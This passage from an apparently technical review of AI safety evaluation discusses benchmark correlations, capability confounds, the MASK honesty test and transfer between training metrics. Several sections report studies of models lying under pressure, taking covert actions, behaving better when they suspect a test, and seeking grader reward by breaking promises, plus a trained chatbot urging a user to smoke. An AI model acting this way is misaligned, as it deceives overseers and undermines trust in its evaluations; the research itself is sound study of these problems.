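| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A version of BLEURT and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

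Like HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench consist of harmful requests, but neither falls in the refusal group. Regrading all the replies with one type of grader would show whether the three factors still appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factors' names summarize patterns in the data, and say they cannot clearly decide between two factors and three.

Petrova and Burden found one general factor that accounted for 60.2% of the variation in their 37 behaviours. It correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability, so capability could account for about half of its variance (0.72² = 0.52). They suggest that training on one behaviour may therefore improve others, but capability, the shared grader or similar training at each company could also produce the same factor.

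### How the choice of models changes a correlation

In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) across 18 models between recognizing safe records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An earlier comparison of seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two.

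Chance alone could explain this. If two benchmarks are unrelated, their rank correlation across n models has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Wang and colleagues found a much stronger link between AgentHarm and a separate test in which they put harmful requests into three known jailbreak templates. They ranked 19 models on both tests and removed the part of each ranking that MMLU and a hard science test could predict. What was left correlated at 0.72, so the kind of knowledge that MMLU and the science test measure does not explain the agreement.

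This is good evidence of convergent validity, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. It is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general, because after the same adjustment its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13. Blanket refusal probably doesn't explain the 0.72 correlation, since AgentHarm scores had almost no relationship with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. But AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and adjusting for a general-knowledge test may not account for the skills an agent needs to succeed.

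The correlation is also imprecise. Models from one developer are not independent, so Wang and colleagues resampled developers rather than individual models and got a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have been 0.46, with an interval that includes zero.

Shared developers can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Here is an invented example with two companies and three models from each:

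| | Refusing harmful requests | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, model 1 | 60 | 74 |
| Company A, model 2 | 65 | 72 |
| Company A, model 3 | 70 | 70 |
| Company B, model 1 | 80 | 94 |
| Company B, model 2 | 85 | 92 |
| Company B, model 3 | 90 | 90 |

Within each company, the models that refuse more are less honest. Across all six models, the rank correlation between refusal and honesty is +0.54, because company B's models score higher on both. If the differences within each company come from refusal training, more refusal training would lower honesty, the opposite of what the overall correlation suggests. Differences between companies can also hide a real link in the same way.

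Real developers do differ this much. Wang and colleagues later extended two of their safety tests to about 40 models from 12 developers. On one test, which measures the share of decisions without blackmail or leaking, the more capable models scored anywhere from 1% to 100%. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones tended to do worse on this test (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was −0.16 in the larger group, and it was positive among some developers' models and negative among others'.

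### Predicting which models become harmful in training

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) asked whether benchmark scores predict how models will behave after further training. They reused the published scores of 11 of the chat models from *Safetywashing*, which have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then trained each model with reinforcement learning to please simulated users.

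Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded advice that was bad for them, and the other half preferred sensible advice. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot replies, "Go for it!" Eshuijs and colleagues measured harm as the largest difference, at any point in training, between how harmfully a model treated the two groups. They ran the experiment in three settings. The table shows rank correlations with harm, so a negative number means that models with higher scores became less harmful.

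| Score before training | Therapy chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Capability score | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Resisting sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| BBQ | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |

Three of the 21 correlations between harm and the seven safety benchmarks were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Two of the three involve Discrim-Eval and have opposite signs. They resemble the correlations for capability, so Discrim-Eval may be measuring differences in capability.

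The sycophancy benchmark is the most promising predictor, at −0.87 for general advice. But capability predicts harm slightly better in that setting, and more capable models tend to be more sycophantic. A partial correlation removes the part that capability explains. With s for the sycophancy score, h for harm and c for capability, it is

(r_sh − r_sc · r_ch) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_ch²))

How much the benchmark adds depends on the correlation between sycophancy score and capability among these 11 models. If it is −0.668, as it was across all 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, the partial correlation is about −0.83, and the benchmark adds a great deal. If it is −0.95, the partial correlation is about −0.11, and the benchmark adds almost nothing. Eleven models are also too few to estimate a partial correlation well.

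Larger models became less harmful as therapy chatbots and more harmful in the other two settings. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the general-advice chatbot that it was a therapist, the positive correlation between size and harm disappeared. If changing a model's role has this much effect, no fixed property of the model can predict how it will behave under training.

Even measuring the harmful behaviour itself before training did not reveal which models were at risk. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began by treating the two groups of users alike. After training as therapy chatbots, the 4-billion-parameter model was more harmful than the two smaller models in its family, while the two larger models had changed much less. The experiment used small models and simulated users, so the individual correlations may not carry over to larger models, but it shows directly that models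 with equal scores can respond very differently to the same training.

### Choosing between correlations and training experiments

Correlations are the better evidence for choosing among finished models. A company choosing a model for its product wants to know whether a good HarmBench score also means a good score on privacy or over-refusal. The answer depends on the models for sale, including closed ones it cannot train. Collecting the data is also practical. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end GPUs for all 53 models, and anyone with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with the published scores.

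Once a developer trains on a metric, or keeps changing a model until it passes, a training experiment is better evidence than correlations across existing models. Correlations can then overstate or understate how much training on one metric will improve another. The translation metrics BLEURT and BERTScore were strongly correlated, yet training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores and sharply lowered BERTScore. Jagadeesh and colleagues used alignment tests that were only weakly correlated across models, but rewarding good conduct improved results on most of them.

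A training experiment can show that refusal training caused over-refusal in one version of Llama 3, but a study of 134 models is a better guide to how common the trade-off is. The two kinds of evidence agree about refusal and over-refusal, which makes the conclusion much safer than it would be with either alone.

Correlations can also reduce the number of training runs an experiment needs. A transfer matrix for ten metrics, with three runs for each, requires training 30 models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench use similar graders and rank models so similarly that a researcher could drop one as a training target and use the saved runs on a metric from another group. The dropped benchmark should still be among the held-out metrics, because scoring a model takes little compute and the two benchmarks' scores may still diverge after training.

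## Ruling out capability gains and other general changes

A safety score can rise after training because the model has become better at tests in general. Suppose a multiple-choice honesty test marks any reply without an option letter as wrong. A model leaves out the letter in 20% of its replies and picks the honest option in 60% of the rest, so it scores 48%. Training on any other multiple-choice test could teach it to write the letter every time. If it then picks the honest option in 60% of all its replies, it gains 12 points without becoming more honest.

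Extra knowledge or confidence can have the same effect, as it may have had in the faithfulness experiments. A score increase from either is a capability confound. Ren and colleagues' correlations in *Safetywashing* don't measure how many safety points a particular capability gain adds.

Even a capability score can rise without the model learning to solve anything new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gains that reasoning models make in RL into three kinds: finishing an answer within the token limit, solving familiar kinds of problem more reliably, and solving problems the model couldn't solve before. Gains of the third kind are rare. Finishing matters on safety tests too, because a grader may fail a reply that is cut off. An easy way to check for this is to count unfinished and unreadable replies before and after training.

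A loss of ability can also raise a safety score. AgentHarm's main score is the average share of a harmful task's grading criteria that an agent meets, and Wang and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a safety score. The benchmark records refusals separately, but they aren't part of this calculation. If an agent attempts every harmful task and meets 60% of the criteria, its safety score is 0.4. If training then makes it worse at using tools, so that it meets only 30%, the score rises to 0.7, although the agent is as willing to do harm as before.

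Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a difficult science test. Low capability doesn't guarantee a high safety score, since the model with the lowest GPQA score got only 0.35 for safety. To find out whether Llama refused the harmful tasks or tried and failed, a researcher would need its refusal rate and its results on harmless tasks that require the same tools.

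### Subtracting the capability gain

To estimate how much of a safety gain comes from capability, a researcher can train another copy of the starting model on a capability task, such as mathematics, with no safety data. In an invented example, this control run raises a general capability score by 10 points and a safety score by 4, which is 0.4 safety points per capability point. The safety training raises capability by 5 points and safety by 6. At the control run's rate, capability accounts for 2 of those 6 points, and 4 remain unexplained:

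unexplained gain = 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4

The calculation assumes that a capability point corresponds to the same number of safety points in both runs. The table shows how the answer changes if it doesn't.

| Hidden difference between the runs | Safety points per capability point | Gain from capability | Unexplained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| The safety training taught facts instead of mathematics, and facts help more on this safety test | 1.0 | 5 | 1 |
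| The control run also made the model behave worse, which cost it 4 safety points | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, the extra ability in the control run was worth 8 safety points, but the worse behaviour hid half of them.

The rate must also stay constant as capability rises. If the first 5 capability points in the control run brought 3 of its 4 safety points, capability would account for 3 of the 6 points in the safety run. A researcher who saved copies of the model during the control run can avoid this assumption by taking the copy that had gained 5 capability points and subtracting its safety gain from the safety run's 6 points.

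Capability gains are harder to correct for when better conduct causes them. A model that learns to check its claims before stating them will probably get more questions right. Subtracting that gain would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

The subtraction also adds noise. If each of the four measured changes has a standard error of 1 point, the unexplained gain of 4 has a standard error of about 1.2, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 6.4. If the control run had raised capability by only 2 points and safety by 0.8, the rate would still be 0.4, but the standard error would be about 2.9 and the interval would include zero. So a control run is of little use unless it raises capability substantially.

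Researchers in computer vision had already developed a statistical version of this idea, called effective robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared image classifiers' accuracy on a standard test with their accuracy on differently collected photographs. Classifiers that did better on the first usually did better on the second, so a method for making them robust deserved credit only for accuracy above this trend:

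effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted from the standard test

If the trend predicts 55% and a classifier gets 58%, the classifier's effective robustness is 3 points. The trend comes from many existing models, so nobody has to train a control copy. For safety scores, however, the trend would also reflect differences in how developers train their models to behave.

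### What other controls can miss

A compute-matched baseline, like the one Jagadeesh and colleagues used in the beneficial-trait experiment, controls for the effects of additional training. But equal compute doesn't guarantee equal capability, because the new data may improve general capability more or less than the data it replaced, so both models still need capability tests.

Another approach is to compare saved copies of the two models that have equal capability scores. If the safety-trained model reaches 70% on a knowledge test at step 300 and the baseline reaches it at step 500, the researcher compares those two copies. They have had different amounts of training, so matching models on capability often means they no longer match on compute.

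Models with equal scores on one capability test can also differ in other abilities. Wang and colleagues adjusted their safety scores for a combination of MMLU and GPQA, which mainly test knowledge. Across 20 models, this combination had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks for agents. It therefore accounts for only about a third (0.60² = 0.36) of the variation in the models' rankings on those tasks, so adjusting for knowledge leaves most differences in agent skill in place.

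After the adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks in the main comparison correlated significantly with success on the customer-service tasks. The adjusted scores could still depend moderately on agent skill, because with so few models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

Researchers can also include a metric that should stay the same if the training worked as intended. For honesty training, this could be a set of factual questions with the same format and grader as the honesty test, but no incentive to lie. If the score on these questions rises as much as the honesty score, the model has probably learned the format or gained knowledge.

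A flat score is evidence against a capability gain only if the score could have risen. A model that already answers 99% of the factual questions correctly has almost no room to improve. Scoring the capability control run on the same questions would help, because a rise there would show that the metric can detect a gain in ability.

### MASK: comparing statements with beliefs

A test that compares a model's answers with the truth rewards knowledge, even when its name refers to honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared the answers with the model's own beliefs instead. They count something as a belief if the model says it consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Each item concerns a proposition that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

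1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false claim about the proposition, for instance in a press statement.
2. The researchers ask about the proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent.
3. A language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the statement under pressure with the belief.

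If what the model says under pressure differs from what it believes, it has lied. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 3%, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. To check the labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases.

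However, MASK does not completely separate knowledge from conduct. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of items on which the model lies, and a response can't count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief about the item. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the items and another on 90%, and each contradicts 40% of its beliefs under pressure. The first lies on 20% of all items and the second on 36%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, although they are equally likely to lie when they have a consistent belief. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which could explain part of the negative correlation between honesty scores and compute. Counting lies only among items with a consistent belief removes this effect, and MASK also reports results calculated that way.

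Evasion can also inflate an honesty score. A model that declines to take a position under pressure hasn't lied, so a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items, the lowest share among ten leading models, but none of them was explicitly honest on more than 46%. At least 27% of Claude's results must therefore have been evasions or missing beliefs. After training a model, a researcher should report the shares of honest answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately.

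Researchers were still using MASK in 2026, including as one of the held-out tests that improved in the beneficial-trait experiment. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for CWM, a coding model from Meta. The other models tested scored close to CWM. Papers don't all describe the score the same way, so comparisons within a paper are safer than those between papers.

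*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of these later papers, provides good evidence that MASK responds to conduct. It used three methods to shift Llama-3.3-70B's internal activations towards honesty while the model wrote. The share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so new knowledge can't explain the gain. The improvement was largest for known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

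MASK tests whether a model will lie under pressure, so a high score does not show that the model would be bad at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game of hidden identities, which also requires skill at lying. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model. The paper does not claim that MASK predicts success in the game.

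MASK also misses some lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often lie about something other than the proposition being tested, or mislead in another way. A language model that read whole replies often found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. The paper considers this less of a problem for comparing models, since large differences should still be visible. This matters more if somebody trains on MASK, because a model could learn to tell the truth about the tested proposition and move the deception elsewhere in its reply.

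### Learning to recognize tests

Separating a model's beliefs from its statements doesn't help if the model tells the truth only when it suspects a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 held-out evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before this training and 0.4% afterwards.

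The models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation might be an alignment test. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that test awareness caused part of the improvement.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and 15% when it doesn't. Before training, it suspects a test in 20% of cases:

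0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4%

After training, it suspects one in 80% of cases and otherwise behaves exactly as before:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%

The measured rate has fallen by almost two thirds, but the model is no safer in situations that it takes for real ones.

Greater awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole fall in o3's rate of covert actions. If awareness reduces covert actions, the original rate among cases where o3 did not suspect a test must have been at least the overall rate of 13%. If that rate stayed the same while the overall rate fell to 0.4%, such cases could make up no more than about 3% of the total (0.4/13), so o3 would have to suspect a test in about 97% of cases or more. This rough calculation treats the 26 evaluations as one pool, but it suggests that some of the improvement was genuine.

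Researchers can't reliably measure a model's awareness of being graded by counting how often the model mentions it. In RL training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

More realistic tests help show whether test awareness contributes to a gain. In the beneficial-trait experiment, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points across all the evaluations and 3.6 on those built from real user conversations. Test awareness could produce this difference, but the evaluations also differ in subject and scoring.

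### Learning to please graders

A model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking. For example, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it decides against cheating on a coding task because a grader would probably notice.

On an honesty benchmark, an honest model and a reward-seeker can give identical answers, because the grader rewards honesty. Training that produced a reward-seeker could thus raise many held-out safety scores at once. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

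1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

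Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because the model may not believe it or may treat it as a test. Given a prompt in which the grader and users preferred different code, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and followed the users' preference.

The documents describe two authorities because an earlier version with only one gave misleading results. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style described as favoured by EU law, because it inferred that the leadership must support EU law. The two authorities now conflict directly, so the model can't infer that they agree.

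Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often a copy shows the behaviour. Unlike a difference in percentages, this measure doesn't shrink just because the rates are close to 0% or 100%. They applied the method to saved copies of o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could succeed only by breaking its promise.

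| Copy of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards task completion changed little. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect. A benchmark whose grader visibly rewards honesty could have the same effect on such a model.

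The researchers also tested neutral coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. Over the RL run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against other authorities. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, its preferences changed comparatively little. This second comparison serves as a control, because if RL had only made o3 more responsive to anything it read in the documents, both kinds of comparison should have changed.

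To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. It also found a larger average shift towards the grader's preference in a version trained to reward-hack (86 percentage points) than in the ordinary model (33 points).

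The o3 results come from copies without safety training and mostly concern coding, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The trend may not appear in other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RL, and did not find it.

Reward-seeking may arise in some models because it works in many kinds of training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, even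 a strategy that is very rare at the start can dominate if the training is diverse enough.

An invented calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each training session doubles the weight of any strategy that earns a reward in it. A habit specific to one environment starts with a weight of 64, and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts with a weight of 1. After ten sessions in one environment, both have doubled ten times, so the habit is still 64 times as heavy. If the ten sessions instead take place in ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit doubles once and reaches 128, while the general strategy doubles ten times and reaches 1,024.

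Reward-seeking can also bias the other controls. A control run that uses RL on coding tasks may increase the model's tendency to give answers that graders reward, which would raise its scores on any safety test where the desired answer is obvious. Subtracting the control's scores would then count this rise as an effect of capability. A compute-matched baseline removes only the reward-seeking that both runs produce equally, so it would miss anything extra the safety-trained model may have learned about what safety graders reward.

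A researcher could test for this by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to a model trained on a safety metric. After honesty training, for example, the researcher would fine-tune one copy on text saying that graders reward honesty and users prefer flattery, and another on text saying the reverse. If both copies remained equally honest on a held-out test, trying to please the grader probably wouldn't explain the transfer. The check requires two more fine-tuned copies for each trained model, or 60 for a matrix of 30 models, so it makes most sense for metrics where training seems to improve almost every other safety score.

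## When transfer differs by direction

Suppose training on metric A raises a model's score on metric B, but training on B doesn't raise its score on A. Metric A may then seem to measure the broader property and so be the better training target. Sun and colleagues made a similar argument when they called unlearning the "more generalizable optimization target" for faithful reasoning.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about two kinds of refusal. The study trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize when a model refuses. Probes trained on safety refusals, where the request is harmful, classified knowledge refusals, where the model doesn't know the answer, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. Probes trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with an accuracy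 of only 0.58 to 0.63. The paper infers that probes learn something more general from safety refusals. But the knowledge probes were more accurate on their own kind of refusal than the safety probes were on theirs, so they may have relied on an easy cue found only in the knowledge questions. If so, a different set of knowledge questions might remove the difference between the two directions.

Two metrics can transfer unequally because of their scales, the amount of training, or how much each score could still rise, so the asymmetry alone doesn't support either conclusion.

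### What one small step predicts

Gradients, which helped to explain how refusal spreads between prompts, also predict transfer between metrics. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of metrics A and B. A small training step on A with learning rate η moves the weights by η·g_A. The two transfers are then approximately

change in B after a step on A ≈ η g_B·g_A

change in A after a step on B ≈ η g_A·g_B

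Transfer measured by a dot product is the same in both directions, because the order of the vectors doesn't change the result. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer between two training examples symmetrically in this way. If the dot product of their gradients is positive, learning either one improves the other.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (1, 2). Increasing the first weight raises both metrics, while increasing the second raises only B. The dot product is 1×1 + 0×2 = 1. With a learning rate of 1, the transfer is 1 in each direction, but A's own gain is 1 and B's is 1² + 2² = 5. The table shows the effect of adjusting for this difference.

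| Basis of comparison | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal learning rate | 1 | 1 |
| Equal distance moved by the weights | 1 | 0.45 |
| Per point of own gain | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the gain from training on the scored metric itself, equal learning rate | 0.2 | 1 |
| The same share, equal distance | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The second row divides each transfer by the length of the gradient that produced it, which is 1 for A and √5 (about 2.24) for B. The third row divides each transfer by the trained metric's own gain. Both rows make A look like the broader metric, although B depends on more of the model. The fourth row, which is how Sun and colleagues expressed some of their results, makes B look broader, using the same two training steps.

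The last row is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For a small step, it is the same in both directions, and rescaling a metric from 0–1 to 0–100 doesn't change it.

Research on training one model for several tasks uses other adjustments. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) takes the ratio of a task's losses (its training errors) before and after a step on another task, and calls the result an "asymmetric measure". Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, divide the dot product by the scored task's loss. If the two tasks' losses are 0.5 and 2, this division alone makes one direction look four times as strong as the other.

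### When the first step is a poor guide

Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Let x and y be the changes in the two weights, and suppose

A = x

B = x + 2y − x²/2

The gradients at the start are still (1, 0) and (1, 2), but B now rewards the first weight only until x reaches 1. A refusal metric that rewards unlimited caution and a quality metric that rewards moderate caution could be related in this way. If the model trains in many tiny steps, the transfers are:

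| Dose (learning rate × steps) | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | −1.50 | 0.95 |

The first row shows no asymmetry, but an experimenter who measured only the last row would report that B helps A while A hurts B.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, found that the gradient predicted the change in loss from a single update well at every step size they tested in nine language models. When they applied updates for two tasks in sequence, the order often began to matter within that range. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) derives the size of this order effect, which grows with the square of the step size. Comparing A-then-B with B-then-A is different from comparing training on A alone with training on B alone, but curvature matters in both. Optimizers such as AdamW, which carry information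 over from earlier steps, can make order matter at even smaller step sizes.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. It measured transfer in both directions between pairs of models, rather than between metrics, from 625 to 25,000 training steps. The gap between the two directions often grew while the same direction stayed stronger, but in one pair the stronger direction switched between 6,250 and 12,500 steps.

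The first check on any asymmetry is therefore to plot dose curves for both directions, as in the overoptimization experiments. These curves also show whether the doses were unequal. If 500 steps on A raise A by 20 points and 500 steps on B raise B by 2, the transfers from the final models are hardly comparable. The researcher can instead compare the copies saved when each model had gained 2 points on its own target metric, then repeat the comparison at equal KL divergence. An asymmetry that appears in both comparisons is more convincing. If a target metric never moves, as with BLEU in the translation experiments, its row can't show how training on it would transfer.

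### Ceilings, noise and unsuitable training data

A score near its maximum has little room to rise. Suppose a model starts at 95% on A and 50% on B. Training on A adds 10 points to B, and training on B adds 2 points to A, so the first transfer looks five times as strong. In log-odds, however, the second gain is larger, at 0.53 compared with 0.41. To test for a ceiling effect, the researcher can add harder items to A until the starting model gets about half of them right, then measure both transfers again.

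Noise in a metric weakens it as a target more than as a held-out score. Suppose A and B measure exactly the same property, but A's grader adds random errors that vary as much as the property itself. A researcher generates several replies to each prompt and keeps the best. If selecting with B raises B by 1 point, it also raises A by 1 point on average, because the errors cancel out. Selecting with A raises B by only 0.71 points, because some of the chosen replies scored well only through grader error. A model trained on the selected replies would show the same difference. Researchers can test for this by grading each reply several times and averaging the results, which should shrink the asymmetry if noise caused it.

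The training data for a metric can also move the weights in a different direction from the metric's gradient. If the data for A moves them in direction d_A, transfer from A to B is η g_B·d_A, which need not equal η g_A·d_B, the transfer from B to A. In the two-weight example, data for A that moves the weights along (1, −1) still raises A by 1 point but lowers B by 1. Training on B with its true gradient raises A by 1, as before.

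In refusal training, Xue and colleagues eliminated almost all refusals of mathematics problems by changing only the harmless examples in their training set. Because the choice of data can matter this much, a researcher should build at least two training sets for each target metric, preferably by different methods. If the transfer from A changes greatly between them, the asymmetry may be due more to the data than to A.

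### When one property is part of another

Transfer between two metrics is sometimes stronger in one direction because the metric used for training is broader. Suppose test A measures only whether a model admits uncertainty, while test B gives half its points for admitting uncertainty and half for resisting flattery. A model starts at 0 on both. Training it to 100 on A raises its score on B to 50, while training it to 100 on B also raises its score on A to 100.

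The researcher can check this explanation by scoring the two halves of B separately, since training on A should raise only the half about uncertainty. Training in stages gives a second check. If a model is first trained to its limit on B, further training on A should add little. If it is trained on A first, training on B should still raise its B score substantially. The same staged training could test Sun and colleagues' suggestion that invariance supports sensitivity but not the reverse.

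Difficulty can produce a similar pattern, because hard questions often require everything that easy ones do and more. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly created training data for a 35-billion-parameter model, with the data aimed at particular parts of a benchmark. In one benchmark, MRCR v2, the model must find a specific earlier reply in a long conversation that contains two, four or eight near-duplicates. Data aimed at the eight-duplicate questions raised scores on the two-duplicate questions by 2.1 points per 10,000 added examples. Data aimed at inputs of 128,000 tokens raised scores on inputs of 32,000 tokens by 1.7 points. Transfer from easier to harder questions was weak or negative, as low as −0.4.

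The data for eight near-duplicates raised the score on its own questions by only 0.1 points per 10,000 examples, but its transfer was 2.1 points. A small own gain therefore doesn't guarantee small transfer. Dividing by own gain is also unreliable when that gain is so small. Here, 2.1/0.1 gives 21 points of transfer per point of own gain, and a slight error in the 0.1 could double or halve that figure.

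The way the agent chose its data may have contributed to this pattern. The agent kept new data that improved either the targeted questions or the benchmark as a whole. Data that didn't improve the targeted questions would be kept only if it helped on other questions, so transfer measured on the kept data would tend to look large.

Training on hard questions doesn't always help with easy ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Neither easy nor hard training questions produced consistent gains across all levels. Transfer was best between neighbouring levels, and when the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than before training. To test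 whether difficulty explains an asymmetry between two safety metrics, one can build subsets on which the starting model scores about equally and see whether the asymmetry remains.

### A direct test of asymmetry

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured transfer between eight tasks, none of them about safety. They used GPT-5-mini to turn research papers on motor control into exercises for each task, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, causal explanations, critiques of methods, and "multi-hop" questions that require two pieces of evidence. Because all the exercises come from the same papers, subject matter is unlikely to explain much of the difference between directions. The study consisted of 751 training runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

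Each run used 6,000 examples. In the runs that measured transfer, Siboni and Rostami divided these equally among one to six tasks and left out the task they wanted to score. They then fitted a regression for each scored task T:

accuracy on T = constant + sum over tasks S of (effect of S on T) × z_S + error

Here z_S is 1 if the mixture contains task S and 0 if it doesn't. They subtracted the average effect of all the tasks on T from each task's effect on T. A centred effect of +5 therefore means accuracy on T rises by 5 points when S replaces an average task in the mixture. On Qwen3-32B, definitions had an effect of +5.27 points on multi-hop questions, while multi-hop questions had an effect of −1.24 points on definitions.

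"Training on One Safety Metric and Scoring the Others" used a bootstrap to test whether two directions really differed. It repeatedly drew a random sample of its mixtures, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between the two effects. The middle 95% of these differences form an interval, and a pair counts as asymmetric if the interval excludes zero. A pair counts as having opposite signs only if the separate interval for each direction also excludes zero.

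| Model and source texts | Asymmetric pairs, out of 28 | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | 14 | 3 |
| Mistral-24B, motor control | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer research | 9 | 0 |

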